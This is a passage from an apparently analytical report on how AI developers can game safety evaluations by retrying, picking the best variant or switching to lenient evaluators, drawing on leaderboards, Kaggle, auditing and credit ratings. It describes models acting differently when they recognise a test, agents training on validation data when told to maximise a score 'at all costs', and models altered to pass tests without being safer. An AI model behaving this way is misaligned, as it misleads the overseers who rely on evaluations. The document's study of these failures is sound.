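Gray Swan's results are also good evidence that shopping can't make every model look safe. The cheating rates ran from 0.8% to 62.8%, and no plausible number of retries would produce a clean test for the worst models. The gaps in Kelly and colleagues' results are just as wide. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers in a family right 92.4% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The scoring rules had little effect on the ranking. Some models lost points because they refused a harmless question or ran out of space before answering,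 but counting all these cases as correct would swap only three pairs of neighbouring models.

*ORAgentBench* (2026) ran the same agent three times on planning problems. The agent's results varied between runs, but it always did best on the easy tasks and much worse on the harder ones. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), the ranking of models stayed the same when the researchers dropped any one judge from the panel, but GPT-5.5 rose from third place to second when it was the only judge of its own answers.

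These stable differences offer some reassurance about the worst models. But frontier developers compete near the top of these tables, and for the most dangerous misuse, even a rare failure may be unacceptable.

A model can also do well on one hazard and badly on another. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material they read, but cheated more often than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer could therefore look good without any retries by commissioning only the tests its model does well on.

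### When a model recognises the test

Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't correct an error that pushes every run in the same direction. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Suppose a model cheats in 4.1% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of all tests. As the evaluator adds runs, the measured cheating rate will settle at about 2%. Recognising half the tests also raises the model's chance of completing 25 runs without cheating from 35% to 60%. If the model recognises every test, it passes on the first attempt, so its developer has no failures to hide.

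Models can notice that they are being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead to the model losing abilities or being kept from release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test, compared with none in a control version, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. Changing evaluators corrects any resulting error only if the new test is harder to recognise. Two evaluators whose tests are equally artificial could both wrongly pass the same model.

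## What private retries did to AI leaderboards

Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, offers a rare chance to count hidden attempts. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores using the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model i a strength π_i and assumes that it beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). The scores are similar to chess ratings. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their battles, and one with a 10-point lead wins about 51%. A high rank brings publicity, although there is no pass or fail.

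Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model under anonymous names, see their scores and publish only the best. They identified the variants by collecting battles from the site between January and March 2025. Meta had 27 private variants there in March alone, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Google had ten, the startup Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then published one model, which took second place.

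Private testing was routine by then. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published by the company that runs LMArena, counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

The Llama 4 entry was also not the model that Meta released. Meta's launch announcement, quoted in the programmer Willison's *llama 4*, gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". LMArena said in a statement that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The standard version ranked only 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

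### How much picking the best adds

Even if all the variants are equally good, the best score will usually be too high, because the developer is picking the luckiest one. Suppose each variant has a true score of 1200, and measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Variants tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1200 |
| 2 | 1206 |
| 5 | 1212 |
| 10 | 1215 |
| 27 | 1220 |
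| 50 | 1222 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of variants, because each new one has to beat the best score so far, which already reflects good luck. Collecting four times as many votes per variant halves the gain.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. With margins of about 20 points on each score, two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. The researchers also entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some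 of that gap may reflect a real difference between the variants.

It is less clear how much a developer could gain by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. These can't both follow from the same assumptions, since testing more variants should never reduce the gain. LMArena argues that the 100-point figure depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. Its own simulation, starting from real Arena data, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. After 3,000 evenly matched battles, a score has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants would score about 14 points too high.

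LMArena's estimate is therefore the better guide to the effect of luck alone. Variants usually do differ, though, and LMArena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping a developer find its best one is part of a benchmark's job. This is a fair defence if the developer's customers want a model that wins votes. But a variant can be truly better at pleasing voters without being better at much else, as the customised Llama 4 shows. Similarly, a developer that finds a variant that is better at passing a safety test but no safer in use has shopped for a result rather than repaired the model.

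The two sides also disagree about who could use private testing. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew about it. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024 and that any developer can submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute. LMArena runs the leaderboard, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it and, by LMArena's count, tested nine unreleased models there in early 2025.

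### Learning from the test

Private variants also gave developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for the site can record every prompt it receives. When Singh and colleagues entered three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models combined received 29.7%. Old prompts help developers prepare for new votes because some recur, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

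To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and tested general knowledge with MMLU, a standard exam.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
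| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve. This shows that a model can improve a great deal on one test's prompts and hardly at all elsewhere. LMArena points out that an AI judge decided the ArenaHard results, so the experiment doesn't show how many human votes a developer would gain.

A developer can beat a test without seeing its prompts, because the scores alone can reveal enough about it. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on the kind of contest run by the company Kaggle, in which participants try to predict hidden labels. Suppose there are 4,000 labels, each zero or one, and a participant knows nothing about them.

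1. The participant submits many lists of random guesses and notes each score.
2. They discard every list that got fewer than half the labels right.
3. For each label, they take the majority guess among the remaining lists, and submit the result.

Each remaining list is right slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these slight advantages. After 1,000 random lists, the luckiest would score about 52.6% and the majority list about 61%, but the majority list would still get only half of any new labels right. When Blum and Hardt ran the attack, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels, and the final list did no better than chance on the other 8,000.

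This is adaptive search. With k submissions and n labels, the error from picking the luckiest list grows only as √(log k / n), while the error from combining the lists grows as √(k/n). A developer could do something similar with a safety score by trying many small changes to a filter and keeping each one that happened to raise the score.

### Limiting what a score reveals

At the time, Kaggle limited how often teams could resubmit and rounded the scores it showed them. But it rounded to five decimal places, which was far too precise to stop the attack. Blum and Hardt propose a method called the Ladder, which hides small improvements:

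1. The organiser chooses a minimum step, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of each team's best error rate.
2. When a team submits, the organiser calculates the new error rate on the hidden labels.
3. If it beats the record by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step, announces it and makes it the new record.
4. Otherwise, the organiser repeats the old record.

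Suppose a team's record is an error rate of 20%. If its next submission has an error rate of 19.6% or 30%, the team hears "20%" again. If the one after that has an error rate of 18.7%, it hears "19%". Since the record can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, the team learns little however often it submits. In the worst case, the gap between the announced record and the team's true best grows roughly as (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples, so even a thousandfold increase in submissions makes little difference.

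The protection does little harm to honest participants. A second version of the Ladder sets the step automatically by requiring each improvement to be large compared with the chance variation between the two submissions being compared. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout" that can answer a wider range of questions. It needs a training set, which the analyst can see, and a holdout set, which stays hidden. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

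1. The analyst asks for an average, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The algorithm calculates it on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, such as one percentage point, to which it adds a little random noise.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training-set figure. The analyst could already calculate this, and learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
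4. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with some noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

An analyst whose findings hold up on the hidden holdout data can ask an enormous number of questions, while one who keeps overfitting, or fitting quirks of the visible data, soon runs out of questions. For a safety test, the training set might be a public collection of prompts and the holdout a secret collection made in the same way. A developer whose model refused 99% of the public prompts and 98.5% of the secret ones would usually learn only that the two results were close.

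Dwork and colleagues also consider yes-or-no answers, which are closer to a pass or fail. If the answers so far amount to k bits of information, the analyst could do at most 2^k different things next, which limits how closely the analyst can fit the hidden data. A developer that stops at its first pass learns even less, because every earlier answer was "fail". It could have planned its tenth submission at the start, in case the first nine failed. If each unsafe submission has at most a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass in ten submissions is at most 50%. For independent attempts, the figure was 40.1%.

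Giving only the verdict therefore reduces adaptive search to plain retrying, but it also leaves an honest developer with no idea what to repair.

### Enforcing a limit

A limit on submissions only works if the organiser knows who is submitting. In June 2015, the organisers of ImageNet, an image recognition competition, announced that a team from the Chinese technology company Baidu had submitted to the test server at least 200 times in under six months, using at least 30 accounts. The rules allowed two submissions a week, or fewer than 50 over that period. The organisers asked the team not to submit again for a year.

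Multiple accounts weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the hidden data needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so 30 accounts would require about 30 times as much. To avoid this, Blum and Hardt suggest comparing each submission with the current holder of every place on the leaderboard instead of with the team's own record. In safety testing, going to an evaluator who can't see other evaluators' records is much like opening a new account.

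Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena's rules still include neither measure. In its reply, LMArena promised to mark some scores as provisional if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. A broader rule from 18 September 2025, recorded in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, labels the score of any model tested anonymously before its release "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

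Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a policy dated 30 April, and its later version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, let developers test several unreleased variants, "subject to our system's constraints". A developer can withdraw a variant early, and only the developer receives the results. Once a test of a released model begins, however, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the model again.

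| Test | Attempts and waiting time | Are poor results published? | Is there a fresh test of the chosen model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, released models (2026) | Testing can't be stopped once it starts | Yes | Votes continue to come in |
| Arena, unreleased variants (2026) | Several variants, with no stated maximum or waiting time | No, only the developer sees them | Yes, new votes after release |
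| Kaggle, as Blum and Hardt described it in 2015 | Limited rate of resubmission | The leaderboard ranks each team by its best score | Yes, separate hidden data decides the final ranking |
| Proposal for Arena by Singh and colleagues | A public limit, such as three variants at a time | Yes, permanently | Not part of the proposal |

New votes are a good way to correct a score inflated by luck. If the old votes still count, 3,000 new ones will halve the inflation left by the first 3,000. But new votes won't lower the score of a variant that a developer has customised to please voters, because the new voters will like it too. Arena's requirement that the tested and released models be identical addresses the Llama 4 problem better, although a developer could still release the customised version to everyone.

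### Why the damage is often small

Reusing a test does much less harm in practice than the theory allows. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, by following the original procedures. Models scored noticeably lower on the new sets, but improvements on the old sets largely carried over, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the ranking of the ImageNet models as remarkably consistent. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final leaderboards of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

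The same holds for much of the automated search for a model's training settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no sign in about 60% of searches that the chosen settings suited the validation data at the expense of new data. However, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that tuning directly on the test set is common, and that earlier studies had not isolated the effect of tuning every competing model this way.

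Bertran and colleagues asked the same question with AI agents as the researchers. Agents based on Claude trained models for eight tasks, such as classifying images and modelling language, and checked their progress against a hidden validation set, in some runs several hundred times. The models' validation scores stayed close to their scores on fresh data. The agents' models were just as good when Bertran's team replaced the validation score with a single bit showing only whether the latest model was the best so far.

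The result was different when the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score "at all costs". At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen data, often because the agent had trained on the validation data. The researchers could detect this inflation by giving a fresh agent a short description of the method and asking it to reproduce the result without the validation data. The fresh agent reproduced none of the 38 inflated results, but 58 of the other 64.

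Several things may explain why ordinary reuse does so little harm. Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so they are far from independent attempts. Bertran and colleagues argue that successful methods are also simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room to fit the quirks of a particular test. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

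Some of this should apply to safety tests. A developer's successive submissions are usually closely related, and it gets a handful of verdicts rather than hundreds of scores. If it makes broad improvements and uses the test only to check them, reusing the test may do little harm.

But the reassuring studies mostly concern rankings, while a safety standard sets a minimum score. Recht and colleagues found that the models' scores fell but their order stayed the same. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests in an old test and 95% in a new one might remain the safest on the market but fail a standard of 98%.

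Safety tests are also much smaller. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), test sets in machine learning typically have at least 10,000 items, and the error from chance shrinks with the square root of the number of items. With StrongREJECT's 313 prompts, that error is more than five times as large as with 10,000. A developer also often learns far more from a safety evaluation than from a leaderboard, because a useful red-teaming report includes the prompts that worked. That puts the developer closer to the position of the agents that had the validation data, although it may not have been told to pass at all costs.

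Kaggle contestants know that hidden data will decide the prize, so they have a reason not to overfit to the public leaderboard. Developers lack that reason in a voluntary safety evaluation, because once they pass, they can release the model without facing a second test.

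## Choosing a lenient evaluator: evidence from auditors and credit ratings

A developer can look for a more lenient evaluator instead of retrying the same test. There is little direct evidence on how well this works for frontier models, but companies can also look for more lenient auditors, and accounting researchers have studied the results since at least 1982.

An auditor checks a company's accounts each year and gives an opinion on them. A clean opinion means the accounts give a fair picture. In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the accounts except for some part of them, and in a going-concern opinion, the auditor warns that the company may not survive. According to *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002), unfavourable opinions are associated with falling share prices, make it harder to raise money and may lead to managers losing pay or their jobs. A company that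 expects an unfavourable opinion therefore has a reason to replace its auditor with a more lenient one, or to threaten to do so in the hope that the auditor will relent.

### The opinion that nobody sees

Opinion shopping is hard to prove because a company normally gets only one audit opinion a year. If it dismisses its auditor and the next one gives a clean opinion, nobody can see what the first auditor would have said about the same accounts.

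In a random sample of companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, Chow and Rice (1982) found that companies changed auditor more often after a qualified opinion. But they didn't systematically move to firms that had given fewer qualified opinions, and limited evidence suggested that switching didn't get them more clean opinions. Several later US studies also found no general improvement in opinions after a switch, and some researchers concluded that shopping was futile.

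Comparisons of this kind can show whether companies that changed auditor got better opinions than before, or better ones than other companies, but not whether they got better opinions than they would have by staying. Suppose 100 troubled companies change auditor. Their old auditors would have given 80 of them an unfavourable opinion, and their new auditors give one to 60. If 60% of the companies that stayed also got an unfavourable opinion, because they were in less trouble at the start, changing auditor would seem to have made no difference, even though it spared 20 companies an unfavourable opinion.

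Lennox (2000), in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, estimated the unseen opinions for companies in the UK. His method works as follows:

1. Take companies that kept their auditor as well as those that changed, and estimate how the chance of an unfavourable opinion depends on last year's opinion, the company's finances and whether the auditor is new.
2. Use these estimates to predict two probabilities for each company: P0, its chance of an unfavourable opinion if it keeps its auditor, and P1, its chance if it changes.
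3. Test whether companies were more likely to dismiss their auditor when P0 was higher than P1.

A company with a P0 of 50% and a P1 of 30% would reduce its chance of an unfavourable opinion by 20 percentage points by changing auditors. If companies in that position dismiss their auditors unusually often, that is evidence of shopping. A company can also shop by keeping its auditor, if that auditor is the more lenient one. Lennox concluded that UK companies shopped successfully, and that they would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decisions about changing auditors. When he left out the companies that kept their auditors, as earlier researchers had done, the evidence of shopping disappeared.

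His later study applied the method to 18,445 US cases between 1996 and 1998 in which a company kept its auditor and 828 in which it dismissed one. In 142 of the dismissals, or 17%, P0 was higher than P1, and Lennox counts these as shopping. Changing auditor cut the predicted chance of an unfavourable opinion by an average of 18 percentage points in these cases, but raised it slightly in the other 686. The average improvement over all 828 dismissals works out at less than two points, which helps to explain why earlier studies missed the shopping.

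The 17% estimates the share of dismissals that were likely to help the company, not the share that managers made for that reason. Some companies gave a reason for the dismissal, most often to pay lower fees. Excluding these dismissals barely changed the result, but most companies gave no reason.

The method also relies on the statistical model including everything that matters. If new managers clean up a company's accounts and also bring in a new auditor, the company deserves its better opinion, but the model may count the change as shopping. In the US data, new auditors were more lenient than old ones towards companies whose last opinion was unfavourable, and stricter towards the rest. So the companies with the most to gain from leaving were often those that had just received a bad opinion, which partly overlaps with what Chow and Rice had already found. Some of these companies may have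 left out of annoyance rather than calculation.

The timing of the dismissals makes shopping more plausible. The dismissals that Lennox attributes to shopping came a median of 28 days before the end of the financial year, compared with 85 days for the others. Late in the year a company has a better idea of what its auditor will say, and a new auditor has less time to find problems.

### Competition between auditors

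Since the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, many US auditors have also had to give an opinion on a company's internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. They must give an adverse opinion if they find a material weakness, meaning a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a serious error. A lesser fault, called a significant deficiency, doesn't require one. Auditors can disagree in good faith about which of the two they have found, and companies can exploit that, as Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016) argue in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*. AI evaluators make a similar judgement when they decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

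Newton and colleagues applied Lennox's method to these opinions. They used 11,361 annual records from 2005 to 2011 for US companies that started the year with one of the four largest audit firms. Companies dismissed their auditors in 322 cases. The companies would have received more adverse opinions if they had made different decisions about which auditors to keep or dismiss.

Shopping was more common where auditors competed closely, for example where the auditor and its nearest rival in the same city had similar market shares. In one version of the analysis, evidence of shopping appeared only in the more competitive half of the markets, but in another it appeared in both halves. The evidence was weaker among companies that stayed with the four largest firms, so part of the leniency may have come from smaller firms. Of the companies that dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year,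 when the signs of shopping were strongest, 54% moved to a smaller firm, compared with 33% of those that dismissed theirs earlier.

These results don't prove that competition causes shopping, because cities with many rival auditors may differ in other ways. The results also exclude markets with only one or two auditors.

A fall in the number of failures doesn't prove shopping either. US companies reported 629 material weaknesses in the first year of the new rules and 141 in 2011, which worried regulators. But Newton and colleagues found no sign that shopping had increased over the period, so the fall must have had other causes, such as better controls or less thorough audits.

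Researchers disagree about whether companies still shop for auditors to avoid going-concern opinions. Newton and colleagues found that companies did so before the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act but not afterwards. A later study found shopping among more than 11,000 distressed companies between 2004 and 2012, according to Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*. The findings may differ because the studies examined different companies. Fewer than 1% of those in Newton's sample received a going-concern opinion, so most had no reason to shop for a better one. Such shopping benefits troubled companies but probably harms investors, according to the American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019).

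The results also vary between countries. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies got better opinions by changing audit firm, but not by changing the partner in charge of the audit. An earlier study found that changing partner did work in China.

Some companies change auditor to get more expertise. The Smith School of Business's *Shopping for a Pretty Picture or An Accurate One?* describes research on companies that moved to another office of the same audit firm. Their going-concern opinions improved, but they tended to choose larger offices with relevant specialists, and the researchers concluded that they mostly wanted a better-informed decision. A developer that replaces a general evaluator with a team of biologists might have an equally good reason.

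### What companies must disclose when an auditor leaves

A US-listed company that changes auditor must announce it publicly within four business days, under Item 4.01 of the SEC's Form 8-K. The contents come from Item 304 of another SEC rule, Regulation S-K. As the law firm Perkins Coie summarises them, the company must disclose:

- whether it dismissed the auditor or the auditor left
- whether the auditor gave an adverse, qualified or otherwise modified opinion in the past two financial years
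- whether the board or its audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, recommended or approved the change
- whether the company and the auditor had serious disagreements

A company must disclose disagreements with its auditor up to the day the auditor leaves, according to SEC staff guidance. A company that dismisses its auditor in time never receives the unfavourable opinion, so a disclosed disagreement may be the only sign of it. The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account of the change, and must disclose any refusal to provide one (SEC, 2008). It can't delay reporting the change until its annual report, even if that is due within days, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*.

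The SEC didn't want to rely only on companies to report themselves. In *Direct filing by accountants when there is a change of accountants* (1988), SEC official Coulson described asking the accountants' professional body to consider requiring departing auditors to tell the SEC if a company had missed a filing. By the time of Lennox's US study, the profession required many departing auditors to notify the SEC directly.

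It isn't clear how much these disclosure rules deter shopping. They do seem to make it more costly, because a 1982 study cited by Lennox found that share prices fell when companies disclosed disagreements with their auditors. But Lennox found shopping in the US despite the rules, and also in the UK, where companies didn't have to notify the stock exchange when they changed auditors. The rules may still have made shopping rarer, but the US and UK studies weren't designed to compare how common it was in each country.

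The notices do help outsiders spot shopping. Lennox used them to see which dismissals the audit committee had approved. Where a committee existed, it approved 38% of the dismissals he attributes to shopping and 65% of the others. Some committees may not have been involved, but committees met about as often in both groups, so Lennox thinks many actively disapproved. Independent directors were also more likely to leave a committee that had disapproved of shopping. An investor who reads that the committee didn't approve a late dismissal therefore has reason to be suspicious.

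The notices can't reveal a threat that works, because the auditor stays and the company has no change to announce.

### Publishing the best of several credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower or a financial product is to repay its debts. Since the 1970s, the issuers who sell the debt have usually paid for the ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, an issuer could propose a product to an agency such as Moody's or S&P and receive a private preliminary rating, or "shadow rating". An issuer that didn't like the rating could keep it private and go to another agency.

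Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show how shopping for ratings can inflate them even if every agency is honest. In their model, two agencies each estimate a product's value with a random error that averages zero. The issuer can buy both estimates and choose which to publish. If it publishes only the higher one, the published rating will be too high on average. With independent, normally distributed errors, the average excess is about 0.56 standard deviations of the error for two agencies and 1.16 for five. The best leaderboard score among several identical models is too high for the same reason.

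An issuer may still prefer to publish both ratings, because investors pay more for a product they are less unsure about. In the model, the price is:

p = (E − ρVx) / r

E is the payoff investors expect, V is the variance, which measures how uncertain they are, ρ is how much they dislike risk, x is the number of units for sale, and r is the return on a safe investment. A second rating reduces V, while hiding a low rating raises E. When a product is simple, the two agencies nearly agree, so the issuer gains little by hiding either rating and publishes both. When a product is complex enough, the ratings differ more and the issuer gains by hiding the lower one. When a product is extremely complex, the ratings are so unreliable that investors largely ignore them, and buying more isn't worth the cost.

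Skreta and Veldkamp use this result to explain why inflated ratings became a major concern only after issuers had paid for ratings for three decades. The rated products had become more complex. Sales of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which bundle many loans or bonds and divide the income among groups of investors, rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006.

The inflation misleads only investors who don't know that issuers are hiding low ratings, because those who know can discount the published ones. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors were relying on past experience with simpler products and would take time to notice the change. The fourth premise about AI evaluations is the same condition, that people who rely on a pass can't correct for the missing failures.

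More competition would make the problem worse in this model, because the issuer would have more ratings to choose from. Making investors pay for ratings would remove the reason to shop, since an investor gains nothing by hiding a bad rating from themselves. But each investor might wait for someone else to pay, and the market could collapse.

### Finding a lenient evaluator or making one lenient

The model assumes that agencies never change a rating to win business. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, tested that assumption on CDOs. If agencies rate honestly and the issuer picks the best result, a CDO with top ratings from two agencies should be safer than a CDO with one, because it has passed two real checks. But if agencies loosen their standards to keep clients, which Griffin and colleagues call catering, a second top rating may not mean the CDO is any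 safer.

A comparison of 2,790 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) found that the highest-rated parts, graded AAA, defaulted more often if both Moody's and S&P had rated them than if only one had. Investors had nevertheless accepted lower returns on the products with two ratings. This pattern doesn't fit pure shopping, but it doesn't prove catering, because issuers may have sought two ratings for some kinds of product and one for others.

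For 716 CDOs, Griffin and colleagues could also see the assumptions each agency used in its calculations. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying loans were to default differed by an average of 30%, and their estimates of how strongly those defaults would be linked differed by 57%. Yet the agencies almost always agreed on the final rating. The researchers found that when its rival's assumptions were more generous, each agency rated more debt AAA than its own model supported. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's, S&P exceeded its own model's AAA amount by 7%. In the opposite case, Moody's exceeded its own by 3.5%.

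Larger upward adjustments predicted later downgrades. If an agency had departed from its model for good reasons, such as information that the model left out, the products with upward adjustments should have performed well. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics only approximate how the agencies influenced each other, but the later downgrades are strong evidence that the adjustments weren't simply better judgement.

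Two former managers at Moody's described the pressure from banks. Eric Kolchinsky told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had been able to refuse only one particularly questionable deal. The banker took it to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. The other manager said that banks would threaten to drop an agency to get their way.

Finding a lenient evaluator and making one lenient produce different evidence, but the two are connected, because a client's threat to leave only works if it can switch to another evaluator.

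| | Finding a lenient evaluator | Making an evaluator lenient |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer does | Tries several evaluators and relies on the most favourable | Threatens to leave or to reduce access, or lets the evaluator fear it |
| Is there a hidden failure? | Usually | Perhaps not, because the evaluator softens the result first |
| Does it help to disclose every attempt? | Yes, readers can see the failures | Not much, because the record may contain only passes |
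| Does a second opinion help? | Yes, if the developer must publish both | Only if the second evaluator doesn't face the same pressure |

Evidence from other kinds of debt is mixed. Griffin and colleagues cite a study of corporate bonds that found no shopping but did find that competition from a third agency, Fitch, inflated the ratings issued by Moody's and S&P. Another study found some shopping for bonds close to the boundary between safe and risky grades. Competition from Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Competition may therefore do more harm when evaluators compete for business from the companies they judge than when they compete for business from the people who rely on the results.

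### How far this applies to AI

Few evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, which makes a lenient one harder to find. A change of evaluator is also easier to notice in a small field, at least if the developer has named the previous one. But there are also few frontier developers, which makes it easier for each one to pressure an evaluator into leniency. A large audit firm can lose one of its thousands of clients without much harm, whereas an evaluator that loses access to OpenAI or Anthropic loses much of what it exists to study. Adding more evaluators, including the licensed auditors that several US bills would create, would give developers more choice, and also more leverage if the evaluators competed for their business.

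New standards help a developer in both ways. If evaluators disagree about what counts as a failure, a developer has more to gain by trying several, as in Skreta and Veldkamp's model of complex products. An evaluator that has given way to a developer is also harder to detect. Griffin and colleagues could compare each agency's rating with the result of its own model, but outsiders can't make a similar comparison if an evaluator has no fixed rule for turning findings into a verdict. However, if customers and regulators think the tests are too unreliable to mean much, a pass is worth less, and developers have less reason to shop for one.

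Evaluators depend on developers for access, which gives developers leverage even when they pay nothing. This is partly why METR let companies leave its pilot silently. A listed company that dismisses its auditor must also hire a new one, whereas a developer in a voluntary system can go without an evaluator. The evaluator may therefore have to choose between a milder report and no report.

Some evaluators are better protected from pressure than the rating agencies were. OpenAI says it doesn't tie its assessors' pay to the result, whereas a bank could avoid most of an agency's fee by rejecting the rating. Government institutes don't need fees from developers, but they still need access. METR has publicly criticised one of Anthropic's arguments about risk and has also worked inside the company, so an evaluator that gives bad news doesn't always lose access. Assigning evaluators at random would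 stop developers from choosing a lenient one, but an evaluator that depends on developers for access could still feel pressure.

The timing of a change of evaluator may matter even more in AI than in auditing, because an evaluator who runs out of time and finds nothing helps the developer. A late change should therefore arouse suspicion, unless the developer can explain why it needed different expertise.

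Researchers would struggle to detect shopping for AI evaluators with the methods they used on auditors. Lennox had more than 19,000 public records from US companies, which were legally required to announce each change of auditor. There are far fewer frontier models, and a developer working under confidential contracts may never announce that it has dropped an evaluator. Even if shopping accounted for 17% of evaluator changes, the share Lennox estimated for auditors, there would probably be too few public records to show it.

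## Resubmitting a model after changes

A developer that repairs its model after a failure has a much better claim to another attempt than one that resubmits it unchanged or looks for a more lenient evaluator. Once the developer has repaired a fault the test found, the old result describes a model it no longer plans to release, and evaluating the replacement requires a new test.

### The case against a cap

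A cap on attempts could keep a safe model off the market. Suppose a model has three unrelated faults and each attempt reveals one of them. If the developer repairs each fault after it is found, the model passes on its fourth attempt. A limit of three attempts would bar the model even though the repairs had made it safe.

A cap would also discourage early testing. An early version of a model is more likely to fail, but testing it leaves time for thorough repairs. If every failure used up an attempt, developers would wait until their own tests suggested the model was ready, and outside evaluators would again see it only days before release. A developer with no attempts left would also have less reason to keep repairing the model.

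If developers repair a model after it fails, a pass on the second attempt can be better evidence of safety than a pass on the first. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, unsafe models pass 5% of attempts and safe ones pass 90%, so a model that passes on its first attempt has a 5.3% chance of being unsafe. On that attempt, 475 unsafe models and 50 safe ones fail. If developers resubmit all 525 once, the chance that a model that then passes is unsafe depends on what they did to the models between attempts.

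| What developers do with the 475 unsafe models | Chance that a model passing on its second attempt is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Leave them all unchanged | 35% |
| Repair 80% and leave the rest unchanged | 1.2% |
| Repair 80% and change the rest so that they pass this test as often as safe models, without being safer | 18% |

If developers repair at least 45% of the unsafe models and leave the rest unchanged, a pass on the second attempt is at least as reassuring as a pass on the first. The last row shows the main weakness in the case for unlimited reapplication. Most developers in that row made honest repairs, but a pass is still much less reassuring than in the row above, because the test can't detect the models that only learned to pass it.

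### When a change is a repair

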